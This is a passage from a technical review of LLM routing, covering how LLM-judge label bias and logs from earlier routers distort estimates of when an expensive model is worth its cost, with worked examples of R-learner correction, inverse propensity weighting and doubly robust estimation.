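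No single threshold works if the flip rate varies across query types. Suppose judges flip 5% of labels on coding queries and 35% on medical ones. A true gain of 0.25 on coding queries appears as 0.23, while a true gain of 0.50 on medical queries appears as 0.15. An operator who can afford the expensive model for only one type would choose coding, even though the model helps twice as much on medical queries.

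A judge that favours one model's style can reverse the sign of a gain. Suppose the expensive model is right 80% of the time and writes tersely, while the cheap model is right 60% of the time and writes confident, well-formatted answers. The judge accepts 85% of terse correct answers and 10% of terse wrong ones, but 95% of formatted correct answers and 50% of formatted wrong ones. It then accepts 70% of the expensive model's answers and 77% of the cheap model's. The expensive model's true accuracy gain of 0.20 appears as −0.07, so the router would choose the cheap model even if both cost the same.

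Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, simulated both kinds of error on four routing benchmarks. They looked at choices between equally good models, one expensive and one cheaper. With symmetric noise in the scores, the expensive model won about half the time. With a small bonus for stronger models, it won 68–79% of the time. When they reassigned the bonuses to models at random, the rate returned to about half.

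Such close choices are common. On three of the four benchmarks, 93–97% of queries had equally good models at different prices. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes the same weakness: routers learn to predict scores but must choose between nearly tied models, so a small prediction error can change the choice.

### RouteLLM's votes and judge labels

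RouteLLM introduced training routers on human preference data supplemented with labels from a language-model judge. Ong and colleagues started with votes from Chatbot Arena, which covered 64 models, so the average pair of models had less than 0.1% of the comparisons. To get enough data, they sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, then treated the top two tiers as one strong model and the third tier as one weak model. The training data kept each query and the winning side but not the answers. A label could therefore come from comparing two models that the router would never use, which adds noise even if every voter judged correctly.

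The researchers then added one of two other kinds of label. The first was GPT-4's judgments of answers from GPT-4 itself and from Mixtral 8x7B, the two models the router would choose between. The second came from about 1,500 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where an answer key determined the winner.

The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models the routers recovered, averaged over all possible shares of calls sent to the strong model. A random router scores about 0.50. Each range covers four router designs.

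| Benchmark | Votes only | Added labels | Votes and added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.39–0.61 | GPT-4's judgments | 0.68–0.80 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.44–0.48 | GPT-4's judgments | 0.53–0.62 |
| MMLU | 0.47–0.52 | Answer key | 0.57–0.60 |

GPT-4's labels raised the average score by 0.21 on MT Bench but by only 0.11 on GSM8K. A language model also graded MT Bench, so the routers may have gained there partly by learning the preferences of such judges. GSM8K problems have definite answers, which leave less room for those preferences. However, the training queries were also more similar to MT Bench than to GSM8K, and Ong and colleagues use such similarity to explain differences between benchmarks.

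The MMLU result is similarly ambiguous. Adding the 1,500 questions, which made up less than 2% of the training data, raised every router's score by at least 0.07. The questions may have helped because their labels were accurate or because they came from the same benchmark as the test, and we cannot tell which from this experiment. The score also cannot detect uniform shrinkage, because it averages over all shares of strong-model calls.

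### Labels from a single answer

Most routing datasets contain one answer per model for each query, so luck affects the label even if the judge is perfect. In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with six models and 200 training queries from each of three benchmarks. They worded each query five ways, keeping its meaning the same, and had every model answer each version five times.

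The best model for a query changed between samples on 97% of queries from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It changed on 67% of reading-comprehension queries and 65% of mathematics queries. Closely matched models can easily change rank between samples, so these rates overstate how often one sample gives a bad label. In a stricter comparison, the single-sample label for reading-comprehension queries disagreed 47% of the time with the label based on all 25 answers.

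Their method, DARS, trains the router on repeated answers instead. Each model's target is its average quality, minus λ times its average cost, minus a penalty for variable quality. Generating 25 answers per model is expensive, but the researchers report that a moderate number gives most of the benefit. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) pools results across groups of similar queries instead of using one outcome per query. Both approaches average out random variation, but not a judge's consistent preference for one model.

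Luck also affects labels from an answer key. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, and each correct guess is labeled as a solved question. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, raises this problem about a routing test in which 79% of the items came from multiple-choice benchmarks and nearly all the items had one right-or-wrong result per model.

### Judge scores compared with an answer key

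In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) measured how far a judge's scores depart from an answer key in routing data. They ran four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 queries from six benchmarks, for a total of 206,756 query–model pairs. The judge scored each answer 0 if it was wrong, 1 if it was partly correct or incomplete, and 2 if it was correct and complete. Each query's routing label was the cheapest model that scored 2.

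Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and the medical exam MedQA, are multiple-choice, so the researchers could also check the chosen letter against the answer key. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge scored 2 and the percentage that matched the key.

| Model | MMLU, judge | MMLU, key | MedQA, judge | MedQA, key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (smallest) | 42.4 | 53.2 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| E4B | 47.3 | 62.1 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
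| 26B-A4B | 54.5 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
| 31B (largest) | 58.3 | 82.1 | 88.8 | 83.3 |

On MMLU, the judge scored every model too low, by 10.9 points for the smallest and 23.8 for the largest. This looks like uniform shrinkage, because a judge that accepted 13% of wrong answers and rejected 32% of correct ones, whichever model wrote them, would reproduce all four MMLU scores to within a point. The largest model's lead over the smallest shrinks from 28.9 points under the answer key to 15.9 under the judge. With w at 0.20, a router using the judge's averages would send MMLU queries to the smallest model, while one using the key would send them to the largest.

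Label flips that occur at the same rates for every model can't explain the MedQA result, because they can only shrink a gain, and the judge's gain (50.7 points) is larger than the true one (40.4). The judge scored the two smaller models too low and the two larger ones 5.5 to 5.9 points too high. Garg and Sagtani suggest that it rewarded the larger models' confident, well-structured medical prose even when the final answer letter was wrong. With w at 0.45, a router using the judge's scores would send MedQA queries to the largest model, but one using the answer key would not.

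The judge had the same weights as the 26B-A4B candidate, so it may have favoured that model's answers. Self-preference alone does not explain the results, because the judge overrated the 31B model on MedQA by almost as much as it overrated the 26B-A4B model, and it underrated the 26B-A4B model by 22.6 points on MMLU. Garg and Sagtani acknowledge the overlap and recommend using a judge from another model family.

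Some of the gap on MMLU may come from a limit on answer length, which cut off 65% of MMLU answers and 57% of MedQA answers. The scoring rules reserve a 2 for complete answers, so a judge that gave a 1 to a cut-off answer with the correct letter was following its instructions. That label is wrong only if the router is meant to get the letter right. The figures based on the answer key also leave out answers with no readable letter, which were most common for the smallest model. Counting those answers as wrong would raise the true gains to about 31 points on MMLU and 42 on MedQA, but the pattern would stay the same.

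### Why the routers always chose the smallest model

Garg and Sagtani trained three routers to predict the cheapest successful model. Two used simple features of the query, such as its length and punctuation, and the third was DistilBERT, a small language model that takes the query's text as input. They trained the routers on 12,000 queries from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested them on 3,000 more.

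The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of the test queries, and the routers were right on 79.3–79.4% because they chose it almost every time. Replacing the features with random numbers or shuffling the labels did not change their accuracy. The imbalance was milder across all six benchmarks, where the smallest model was the label for 61% of the queries that at least one model solved.

This collapse can happen even with perfect labels. A classifier that maximises accuracy picks the most likely label, and the labelling rule favours the cheapest model. In an example from *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, a small model succeeds on 60% of queries. If ties go to the cheaper model, "small" is the most common label, even though only a mid-sized model meets the operator's quality target.

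The rule m(q) > w avoids the problem. Suppose the small model succeeds on 60% of queries of a certain type and a larger one succeeds on 90%. The gain m(q) is 0.30, so if w is 0.20, the rule correctly picks the larger model, even though "small" is still the most common label. A router can apply this rule if it is trained to predict each model's chance of success instead of the cheapest model that succeeded.

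Garg and Sagtani recommend giving rare labels more weight in training. Reweighting stopped the collapse, and their balanced classifier correctly identified some queries for every model, which they take as evidence that the task is learnable. But the classifier found only 31% of each model's queries on average, compared with 25% for a random choice among four models, and its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%, so it was not a useful router.

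Routers can also collapse towards the most expensive model. Lai, Chen and Ye found that as budgets grew, several routers sent nearly every query in the RouterBench benchmark to GPT-4, although a router with perfect knowledge would have sent it fewer than 20%. This happened because the routers had learned a general preference for strong models. Among equally good models, three kinds of router chose the expensive one 79–98% of the time. This rate was 93–99% when only each model's average predicted score was used, and fell to 46–49% when the averages were removed.

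The two results are compatible. When a router has little information about a query, it defaults to the model with the best average score if it predicts scores, and to the most common label if it predicts the winning label. Which label is most common depends on how the developers break ties. Lai, Chen and Ye found a much weaker bias toward expensive models in routers that predict the winning label.

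### The claimed cost of 13–17 points

Garg and Sagtani estimate that the collapse loses 13–17 percentage points on knowledge tasks. The lower figure is the gain on MMLU measured with the answer key, 28.9 points, minus the gain measured by the judge, 15.9. Both gains come from the same answers, and the calculation does not involve a router. The upper figure also includes the effect of cut-off answers, but they do not show how they calculated it. On MedQA the judge overstated the gain by 10.3 points, so its labels would send too many queries to the large models there, not too few.

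Errors in the MMLU and MedQA labels also cannot have caused these routers to collapse, because all three trained only on Alpaca and the researchers used MMLU and MedQA only for testing. Garg and Sagtani nevertheless argue that mislabelled MMLU queries suppressed the routers' training signal. The Alpaca labels may contain similar errors, but Alpaca has no answer key, so the study has no clean labels to check them against.

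The paper also reports larger gaps, of 28 points on MMLU and 44 on MedQA, between the collapsed router and the best achievable accuracy. The router's MedQA figure, 39.2%, appears to be its agreement with the judge's labels, not the accuracy of its answers. It is close to 39.3%, the share of MedQA questions solved by any model for which the judge labeled the smallest model the right choice. The figure it is compared with is the largest model's accuracy, which a router could match only by calling large models far more often. The gap therefore mixes two measures and doesn't account for cost.

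A direct test would train one router on the judge's labels and another on the answer key, using the same MMLU queries, and compare the two routers at equal cost. Without that test, the data show that a judge can misstate the gain from a larger model by 10 to 13 points in either direction, but not how much quality a router loses as a result.

### Meta-Router and the effect of changing the judge

An operator could avoid judge bias by training only on clean labels, but expert labels are expensive. In *Meta-Router*, Zhang and colleagues use a few clean labels to correct many cheap ones. Let m(q) be the average gain that a trusted evaluation would record for queries like q, and j(q) the average gain that the judge records. The judge's bias is the difference:

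Δ(q) = m(q) − j(q)

Nobody can observe this difference directly if each query has only one kind of label. Medical trials have the same problem because each patient receives either the drug or the placebo. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of evaluator as the treatment. The query is the patient, the clean evaluation is the drug, the judge is the placebo, and the recorded gain is the outcome. Δ(q) is then the average effect of the treatment on queries like q, and statisticians have standard methods for estimating it.

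One such method, the R-learner, starts with two ordinary predictions. The first, g(q), is the average recorded gain for queries like q, whichever evaluator produced it. The second, p(q), is the probability that a query like q has a clean label. Let t be 1 for a clean label and 0 for a judge's label. The average gain with a given evaluator is j(q) + t · Δ(q), and averaging over both evaluators gives g(q) = j(q) + p(q) · Δ(q). Subtracting removes j(q) and leaves

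expected gain − g(q) = (t − p(q)) · Δ(q)

The R-learner chooses the function Δ that makes the two sides match as closely as possible, by minimising the sum of

[recorded gain − g(q) − (t − p(q)) · Δ(q)]²

Suppose 10% of the queries on some topic have clean labels, with an average gain of 0.10, and the judge's labels on the rest average 0.50. Then g(q) is 0.46. For the clean labels, the left side averages 0.10 − 0.46 = −0.36 and t − p(q) is 0.9, so Δ(q) is −0.40. For the judge's labels, the left side averages 0.04 and t − p(q) is −0.1, which also gives −0.40.

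The method then adds Δ(q) to every judge label on the topic, so a win for the expensive model counts as 0.60 instead of 1 and a tie as −0.40 instead of 0. The corrected labels average 0.10, the same as the clean ones, and the router trains on both sets together. With w at 0.20, it now chooses the cheap model, whereas with the uncorrected judge labels it would have chosen the expensive one.

The two evaluations must use comparable scales. A judge's verdict is −1, 0 or 1, while a clean gain may be a difference in points. Zhang and colleagues rescale the clean gains to have the same variance as the judge's labels. Without this step, their routers no longer clearly beat one trained on clean labels alone. Rescaling leaves the gain without a natural unit, so they advise operators to choose w by checking cost and quality on held-out clean labels.

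### Results on HealthBench

The main test used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 healthcare conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The router chose between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5-mini produced the clean labels by scoring each answer against the physicians' criteria, and the judge labels by comparing the two answers without the criteria. Gemini's gain over Gemma was 0.47 higher on average in the judge labels than in the clean labels, so the judge favoured Gemini too much when it lacked the criteria.

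In each of 200 random splits, Zhang and colleagues set aside 500 queries for testing, gave 100, 500 or 1,000 of the others clean labels, and left the rest with only judge labels. They compared the routers' gains over random routing at every share of calls to Gemini.

Routers trained on the corrected labels did best, especially when there were few clean labels. Training on the judge's labels alone, or pooling them with the clean labels without correction, gave little improvement over random routing. Subtracting the average bias from every judge label worked no better than pooling. The bias must therefore vary between queries, since a constant bias would not change which queries the judge-only router ranks highest. The correction also helped when Grok 4 Fast replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge.

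The results were less consistent on PRBench, a set of expert-written law and finance tasks. Only 676 of its queries were suitable, and 50 to 150 of those had clean labels. The R-learner had no clear advantage over the simpler methods there, but a related estimator, the doubly robust learner, consistently beat them.

The main weakness of both tests is that the clean labels also came from a language model, GPT-5-mini, applying the physicians' criteria. If GPT-5-mini gets a medical point wrong, the error can enter the judge labels, the clean labels and the test scores, and no correction would remove it. The experiments show that the method can recover the effect of giving GPT-5-mini the physicians' criteria, but not that it can recover the physicians' own judgments. Zhang and colleagues cite HealthBench's finding that GPT-4.1, when given the criteria, agreed with physicians about as well as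 experts did (a macro F1 score of 0.709). They expect GPT-5-mini to do similarly but did not check it against physicians, and they acknowledge that direct expert validation would be better.

### The need for overlapping queries

The R-learner can estimate the bias only for kinds of query that have both clean and judge labels. If p(q) is 0, then t − p(q) is 0 for every label on that kind of query, and any value of Δ(q) fits equally well. The HealthBench test met this condition because the researchers chose at random which queries received clean labels.

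Real datasets often have clean labels and noisy labels on different kinds of query. RouteLLM's answer key covered only exam questions, while its votes came from open-ended chats. A correction learned from such data would work only if the bias on exam questions carried over to chats. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to draw the queries for both sets of labels from the same traffic. For existing datasets, they propose dropping judge labels on queries unlike any in the clean set, but leave this to future work.

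The choice of queries for clean labels must also not depend on anything else that affects the gain. Suppose a company sends a query to experts only after a user complains about the expensive model's answer. The clean labels would then come mostly from that model's failures, and the method would treat the effect of this selection as judge bias.

### Testing a router with a different judge

If one judge both labels the training data and grades the finished router, the router can score well by learning that judge's preferences. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *MultiTurnRoute* by using separate judges for labeling and grading. Their router, Chain-of-Route, chooses a model at each turn of a conversation. It predicts quality from the conversation so far, and cost partly from how much of the conversation each model has already processed and stored.

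In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 both labelled the training answers and graded the routers. The researchers chose it from four candidates because its scores correlated best, at 0.84, with human ratings of 500 answers. As a check, they relabelled the training answers with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, retrained all the routers and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade them. They then swapped the two judges.

The table compares Chain-of-Route with the strongest competing method, which also reads the conversation history. The overall score is the area under the curve of quality against cost, where higher is better. The relative cost is the lowest cost at which the router matches the quality of the strongest model.

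| Training judge | Test judge | Overall score, Chain-of-Route | Overall score, rival | Relative cost, Chain-of-Route | Relative cost, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.719 | 0.693 | 0.642 | 0.761 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.737 | 0.704 | 0.608 | 0.746 |

Chain-of-Route stayed ahead in both checks, so its lead does not depend on being graded by the judge that labeled its training data. The lead was slightly smaller with separate judges, possibly because some of it came from one judge's preferences. Xue and colleagues did not test the newer judges in both roles at once, so the change of judges could also explain the difference.

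Checking with a second judge can reveal only the preferences that it doesn't share with the first. If both judges favour long answers, a router that learned to pick wordy models would pass the check. The RewardBench comparison showed that strong judges from different companies share errors. The check with a second judge is also a weak test of label quality because some of Chain-of-Route's lead comes from its better cost estimates, which don't depend on a judge. Human ratings helped to choose the original judge, but people did not grade the routers' choices.

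## Routers trained on logs of an earlier router

Logs from an earlier router, like a judge's mistakes, can distort a new router's estimate of how much an expensive model adds. This can happen even if every label is correct, because the earlier router decided which model answered which query.

### How a log can reverse the order of two models

Suppose a company has logged 1,000 queries, 500 easy and 500 hard. Its old router sent 90% of the easy queries and 10% of the hard ones to a cheap model, and the rest to a strong model.

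| Queries | Sent to cheap model | Its success rate | Sent to strong model | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 0.90 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Hard | 50 | 0.30 | 450 | 0.80 |

The strong model is better on both easy and hard queries, but the cheap model has the higher success rate in the log. The cheap model succeeded on 405 easy queries and 15 hard ones, which is 84% of its 500. The strong model's expected rate in the log is only 81.5%, because most of its queries were hard. If each model had answered all 1,000 queries, the cheap one would have succeeded on 60% and the strong one on 87.5%.

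This error is selection bias. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, warn of the same reversal when a router gives harder queries to a larger model. A longer log would not remove the bias, because the two averages would converge to 0.84 and 0.815. A developer who trusted these averages and sent every query to the cheap model would cut the overall success rate from 83% to 60%.

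The bias can arise because the log records only the outcome of the model that the router chose. If every model had answered every query, each average would cover the same queries and the bias would disappear. This kind of partial record is called bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler sees the payout of only the arm they pulled. Wei and colleagues and *OrcaRouter* both treat routing as a contextual bandit, in which the router receives some context, here the query, before it chooses.

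There are three standard ways to estimate how a model would have done on all the queries. Below, x stands for the recorded features of a query (here, whether it is easy or hard), and p(a | x) is the propensity, the probability that the old router sent such a query to model a.

### Outcome regression

Outcome regression, also called the direct method, trains a predictor r̂(x, a) of model a's result on queries with features x. The developer then predicts every model's result on every query and averages the predictions. In the example, the predictor learns the four success rates in the table, so the estimates are

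cheap model: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

strong model: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875

This method doesn't need the propensities, but its predictions must be accurate even for queries that a model rarely received. Real queries aren't labeled easy or hard, so the predictor has to infer difficulty from the text. If it can't, it predicts 0.84 and 0.815 for every query and reproduces the selection bias.

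A subtler mistake is to assume that the strong model adds the same amount on every query. A least-squares fit to the log then estimates a gain of 0.275 on both easy and hard queries, but the true gains are 0.05 on easy queries and 0.50 on hard ones. If the strong model is worth its extra cost only when the gain exceeds 0.20, the new router would wrongly send easy queries to it. The average gain is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

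### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting divides each logged outcome by the probability of the choice that produced it:

value of a = (1/n) · sum of y / p(a | x) over the queries sent to a

Here y is the recorded outcome and n is the number of queries in the whole log. A hard query had a 10% chance of going to the cheap model, so each one that did stands for ten hard queries. The estimates are

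cheap model: (405/0.9 + 15/0.1) / 1,000 = (450 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.60

strong model: (47.5/0.1 + 360/0.9) / 1,000 = (475 + 400) / 1,000 = 0.875

The same method can evaluate a new router before deployment. Each outcome gets the importance weight π(a | x) / p(a | x), where π is the new router's probability of making the logged choice. A router that sends all easy queries to the cheap model and all hard ones to the strong model would score (405/0.9 + 360/0.9) / 1,000, or 0.85. A router makes one choice per query instead of one per token, so these weights are usually far smaller than those for reward models.

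Inverse propensity weighting needs accurate propensities, the probabilities with which the old router chose each model for a given query, but it doesn't need to predict how well a model will answer. Propensities are easy to log if the old router chose at random with known probabilities. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate them from the log.

The method's main weakness is variance. Suppose the earlier router happened to send 60 easy queries to the strong model instead of 50, and the model succeeded on 57. Its success rate on easy queries is still 95%, but the estimate rises from 0.875 to 0.97 if nothing else changes. Dividing by the total weight instead of by n lowers the estimate to 0.88. Across many logs of 1,000 random queries, the basic estimate for the strong model has a standard deviation of 0.067, compared with 0.010 if the model had answered every query.

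Tiny propensities make this much worse. If the old router had sent only one hard query in 1,000 to the cheap model, about 86% of logs would contain no success by the cheap model on a hard query, and the estimate would be close to 0.45. In the other 14%, each such success would add 1.0, so the estimate would be about 1.45 or higher. The average over all logs is still 0.60, but no single log's estimate is close to that.

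Developers often cap the weights to avoid such extremes, but capping biases the estimate. With a cap of 5 in the original example, the estimate for the strong model drops from 0.875 to 0.64, because each easy query it answered now counts as five queries instead of ten.

### The doubly robust estimator

Dudík, Langford and Li combined the two methods for contextual bandits in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). Their doubly robust estimator starts with the regression's prediction and uses the weighted outcomes to correct it. For the model that answered the query, the estimate is

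Ŷ(x, a) = r̂(x, a) + (y − r̂(x, a)) / p̂(a | x)

where p̂ is the estimated propensity. For the other models, it is simply r̂(x, a).

Suppose the regression ignores difficulty and predicts 0.84 for the cheap model on every query. On the 50 hard queries that the cheap model answered, the prediction is too high by 0.54 on average. Dividing by the propensity of 0.1 gives an average correction of −5.4 for each, and averaging over all 500 hard queries gives −0.54. The estimate for hard queries is therefore 0.30, the true value. The same method corrects the estimate for easy queries by +0.06, and the overall average is 0.60.

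If the regression is right and the propensities are wrong, the prediction errors average zero, and dividing them by the wrong number makes no difference on average. In general, the bias for a given kind of query is

(r̂ − r) · (1 − p/p̂)

where r and p are the true values. The bias is zero if either factor is zero. If both are slightly wrong, the two errors multiply. For example, if the prediction is too high by 0.10 and the estimated propensity is 0.125 instead of 0.10, the bias is 0.10 × 0.20, or only 0.02.

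The estimator also reduces variance, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors. With an accurate regression, the standard deviation for the strong model falls from 0.067 to 0.018. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) extends the method to policies that keep learning as they run, as some routers do.

The next table gives the expected estimates for the cheap model, whose true success rate is 0.60.

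| Situation | Outcome regression | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts are right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The regression ignores difficulty | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The developer assumes a propensity of 0.5 for every query | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| The log does not record difficulty | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The cheap model never received hard queries | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

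The last row assumes that the regression extends the cheap model's results on easy queries to hard ones. The doubly robust estimator protects against a mistake in one of its two parts, but it can't supply information missing from the log.

### Hidden reasons for routing

All three methods assume that, among queries with the same recorded features, the old router's choice was independent of how well each model would do. This assumption, called ignorability or unconfoundedness, fails in the example if the log omits difficulty. Half of all queries went to each model, so every propensity is estimated as 0.5, and inverse propensity weighting gives 420/0.5 = 840 successes per 1,000 queries, a success rate of 0.84 again.

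Routers usually choose a model based on the query, and the log normally contains the query's text. But routing may also depend on other factors, such as the customer's subscription or how busy the servers are. These factors cause bias if they are also related to the outcome, for example because paying customers ask harder questions. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove the bias.

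The problem is worse when users choose the model. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. Those ratings don't show how readers in general would rate the model. In coding, a developer's familiarity with a project may affect both which assistant they use and whether its changes work.

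Jin and Syrgkanis prove that two other sources of data can solve this problem. The developer reruns each model on stored prompts to see what it would have answered, and runs a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The experiment gives r*(x, m), the average outcome when prompt x receives answer m. The value of model a on prompt x is then the average of r*(x, m) over the answers from rerunning a. The comparison is valid without the log, but the log can make the estimates more precise.

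The proof requires that the experiment include answers like those from the reruns, and that users' hidden traits not affect the answer once the prompt and model are fixed. The second condition generally fails in longer conversations, where users react to earlier answers. The model must also affect the outcome only through its answer, so the method would fail if users rated a model higher because they recognised its name.

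Without an experiment, a developer can ask how strong the hidden reasons would have to be to change the conclusion. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that hidden reasons multiply or divide the odds of a choice by at most Λ. A Λ of 1 means no hidden reasons. If the example log omits difficulty, the apparent odds of choosing the cheap model are 1 to 1, but the true odds are 9 to 1 for easy queries and 1 to 9 for hard ones. The correct Λ is therefore 9.

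| Assumed Λ | Possible values, cheap model | Possible values, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.815 |
| 2 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.72–0.86 |
| 9 | 0.47–0.91 | 0.45–0.90 |

At Λ = 9, the ranges contain the true values of 0.60 and 0.875 but overlap too much to show which model is better. At Λ = 2, neither range contains its true value. The developer can't determine the right Λ from the log and has to choose it from prior beliefs about how the routing worked.

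### Queries never sent to a model

Inverse propensity weighting also needs coverage, or "full support", which means that the old router must have had some chance of choosing any model the new router might choose for the same kind of query. Where it had none, the log has no outcomes to reweight, and the method in effect treats the missing rewards as zero. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that the size of the resulting bias is the expected reward on the missing choices.

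If the old router had sent every easy query to the cheap model, the strong model's estimate would be 0.40 instead of 0.875, because only its successes on hard queries would count. The strong model would appear worse than the cheap one, which scores 0.60. The error can also favour an untried model. If the reward is quality minus cost and is negative for every model in the log, an untried model looks best because its implied reward is zero.

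Router logs often lack coverage. A router that always picks the model with the highest score gives that model a propensity of 1 and every other model a propensity of 0, so no two models answer queries with the same features. A new model has no logged outcomes, which matters for routers such as *OrcaRouter* that let operators add models between deployment periods.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that existing methods can fail catastrophically on such logs. They examine three remedies:

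- **Restrict the actions.** The new router may choose only models that the old one tried on similar queries. This is safe, but the router can't discover that an untried model would have done better.
- **Extrapolate the rewards.** A regression fills in the missing outcomes, as in the doubly robust estimator. The result depends entirely on the regression wherever data are missing.
- **Restrict the policies.** The developer considers only new routers whose choices stay mostly within what the log covers.

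None of these supplies the missing outcomes. A developer can get them by running the untried model on stored queries or by letting the live router explore.

### Near-ties and multi-step tasks

Even good coverage may not be enough to tell two similar routers apart. *Beyond IPS* (2026) reports a test on a large advertising system that ranks ads by how likely people are to click. Six policies each served a share of live traffic, so the researchers could compare estimates from the log with real click rates. They had no recorded propensities, so they estimated the weights and capped them at 20.

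Their method's estimate for the best policy was only 0.15% higher than for the runner-up, with a 95% interval from −0.31% to 0.60%. The two policies switched order in 24 of 50 random subsamples. The paper concludes that a log could not reliably show which was better and recommends a live test. Routers can face the same problem, since many candidates differ only slightly in quality or cost.

Logs are also much less useful when a router can switch models partway through a task. Suppose an old log shows a cheap model working through ten steps of a coding task, and a new router would switch to a strong model at step three. The strong model might edit different files, so the logged results of steps four to ten no longer apply. *The Replay Gap* (2026) shows that replaying logged outcomes, which can work for single questions, does not work for agents that switch models mid-task. Reweighting the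 logs doesn't easily fix this, because each model's action is free-form text, and the logged model would almost never have written the same text as the new one.

### Causal LLM Routing

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, train a router from a log that contains one model's outcome per query. They define the utility of a model's answer as accuracy minus λ times cost, and their method has three steps:

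1. A small neural network for each model predicts its utility from an embedding of the query, and a separate model estimates the propensities.
2. The doubly robust formula combines the two into an estimated utility Ŷ(x, t) for every model t on every training query. The researchers clip extreme values at the 5th and 95th percentiles.
3. A router network with output f(x) trains on these utilities to minimise regret, the utility lost by not choosing the best model.

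A hard choice of one model has no useful gradient, so during training the router spreads probability over the models with a softmax function. The loss for one query is

Ŷ(x, t*) − sum over t of Ŷ(x, t) · softmax(f(x))ₜ

where t* is the model with the highest estimated utility. Suppose the estimated utilities are 0.30 for the cheap model and 0.80 for the strong one, and the router gives the cheap model a 40% chance. The loss is 0.80 − (0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.80), or 0.20. If the estimates are 0.90 and 0.95, the loss is only 0.02, so training concentrates on the queries where a wrong choice costs most.

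The regret loss also handles noisy utilities better than the simpler method of training a classifier to predict t*. A single doubly robust estimate can be extreme. In the running example, a hard query that the cheap model happened to solve gets an estimate of 0.30 + 0.70/0.1, or 7.3. Even with perfect predictions and propensities, the cheap model would have the higher estimate on 82% of easy queries, although the strong model succeeds slightly more often. The classifier would therefore choose the cheap model for easy queries, even if cost didn't matter. Over many similar queries, the regret loss depends on the average estimates, 0.90 for the cheap model and 0.95 for the strong one, so minimising it leads the router to choose the strong model. This works only if the network doesn't memorise individual queries, because the loss on each one is lowest when the network puts all the probability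 on t*.

### Results on SPROUT

The main test used SPROUT, a benchmark with answers from 13 models to 44,241 queries. SPROUT has complete labels, so the researchers simulated a log by keeping only one model's outcome for each training query, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the average utility on test queries. A higher λ puts more weight on cost.

| Training method | λ = 0 | λ = 500 | λ = 1,000 |
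|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected baseline | 66.9 | 54.1 | 39.0 |
| Outcome regression, neural network | 83.3 | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| Outcome regression, nearest neighbours | 84.5 | 63.4 | 57.0 |
| Doubly robust utilities, regression | 83.5 | 63.6 | 54.6 |
| Doubly robust utilities, classifier | 84.2 | 64.0 | 54.9 |
| Doubly robust utilities, softmax regret (full method) | 85.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 |
| Complete labels for all 13 models | 86.0 | 67.0 | 58.8 |

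At λ = 0, the full method came within about a point of a router trained on complete labels, although it was trained on one-thirteenth as many outcomes. This result is useful to operators who can't afford to run every model on every query.

However, plain outcome regression accounted for 16.5 of the 18.1 points between the baseline and the full method. Using doubly robust utilities in an otherwise similar regression added 0.2 points, which is within the variation between trials, and the regret loss then added 1.4. Nearest-neighbour regression, which uses neither propensities nor the regret loss, was 0.5 points behind the full method at λ = 0 and level with it at λ = 1,000.

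The 16-point gap between the baseline and outcome regression is puzzling. At λ = 0, cost plays no part, and both methods predict accuracy without using propensities. Tsiourvas and colleagues say that the baseline ignores selection bias, but they describe it too briefly to explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from a weak baseline.

The results were less favourable on RouterBench, which has 11 models. With the same kind of embedding, the full method scored 77.8 at λ = 0, compared with 75.1 for neural-network regression. At λ = 1,000 it scored 47.6, below the regression's 50.2.

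The router may also have done little routing at some settings. On SPROUT, the full method scored 73.89 at λ = 200 and 70.47 at λ = 300, each with a standard deviation of 0.00 over ten trials. Ten routers trained on different random logs would be unlikely to score the same unless they all sent every query to one model. Tsiourvas and colleagues don't report how well the best single model would have done, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from matching models to queries.

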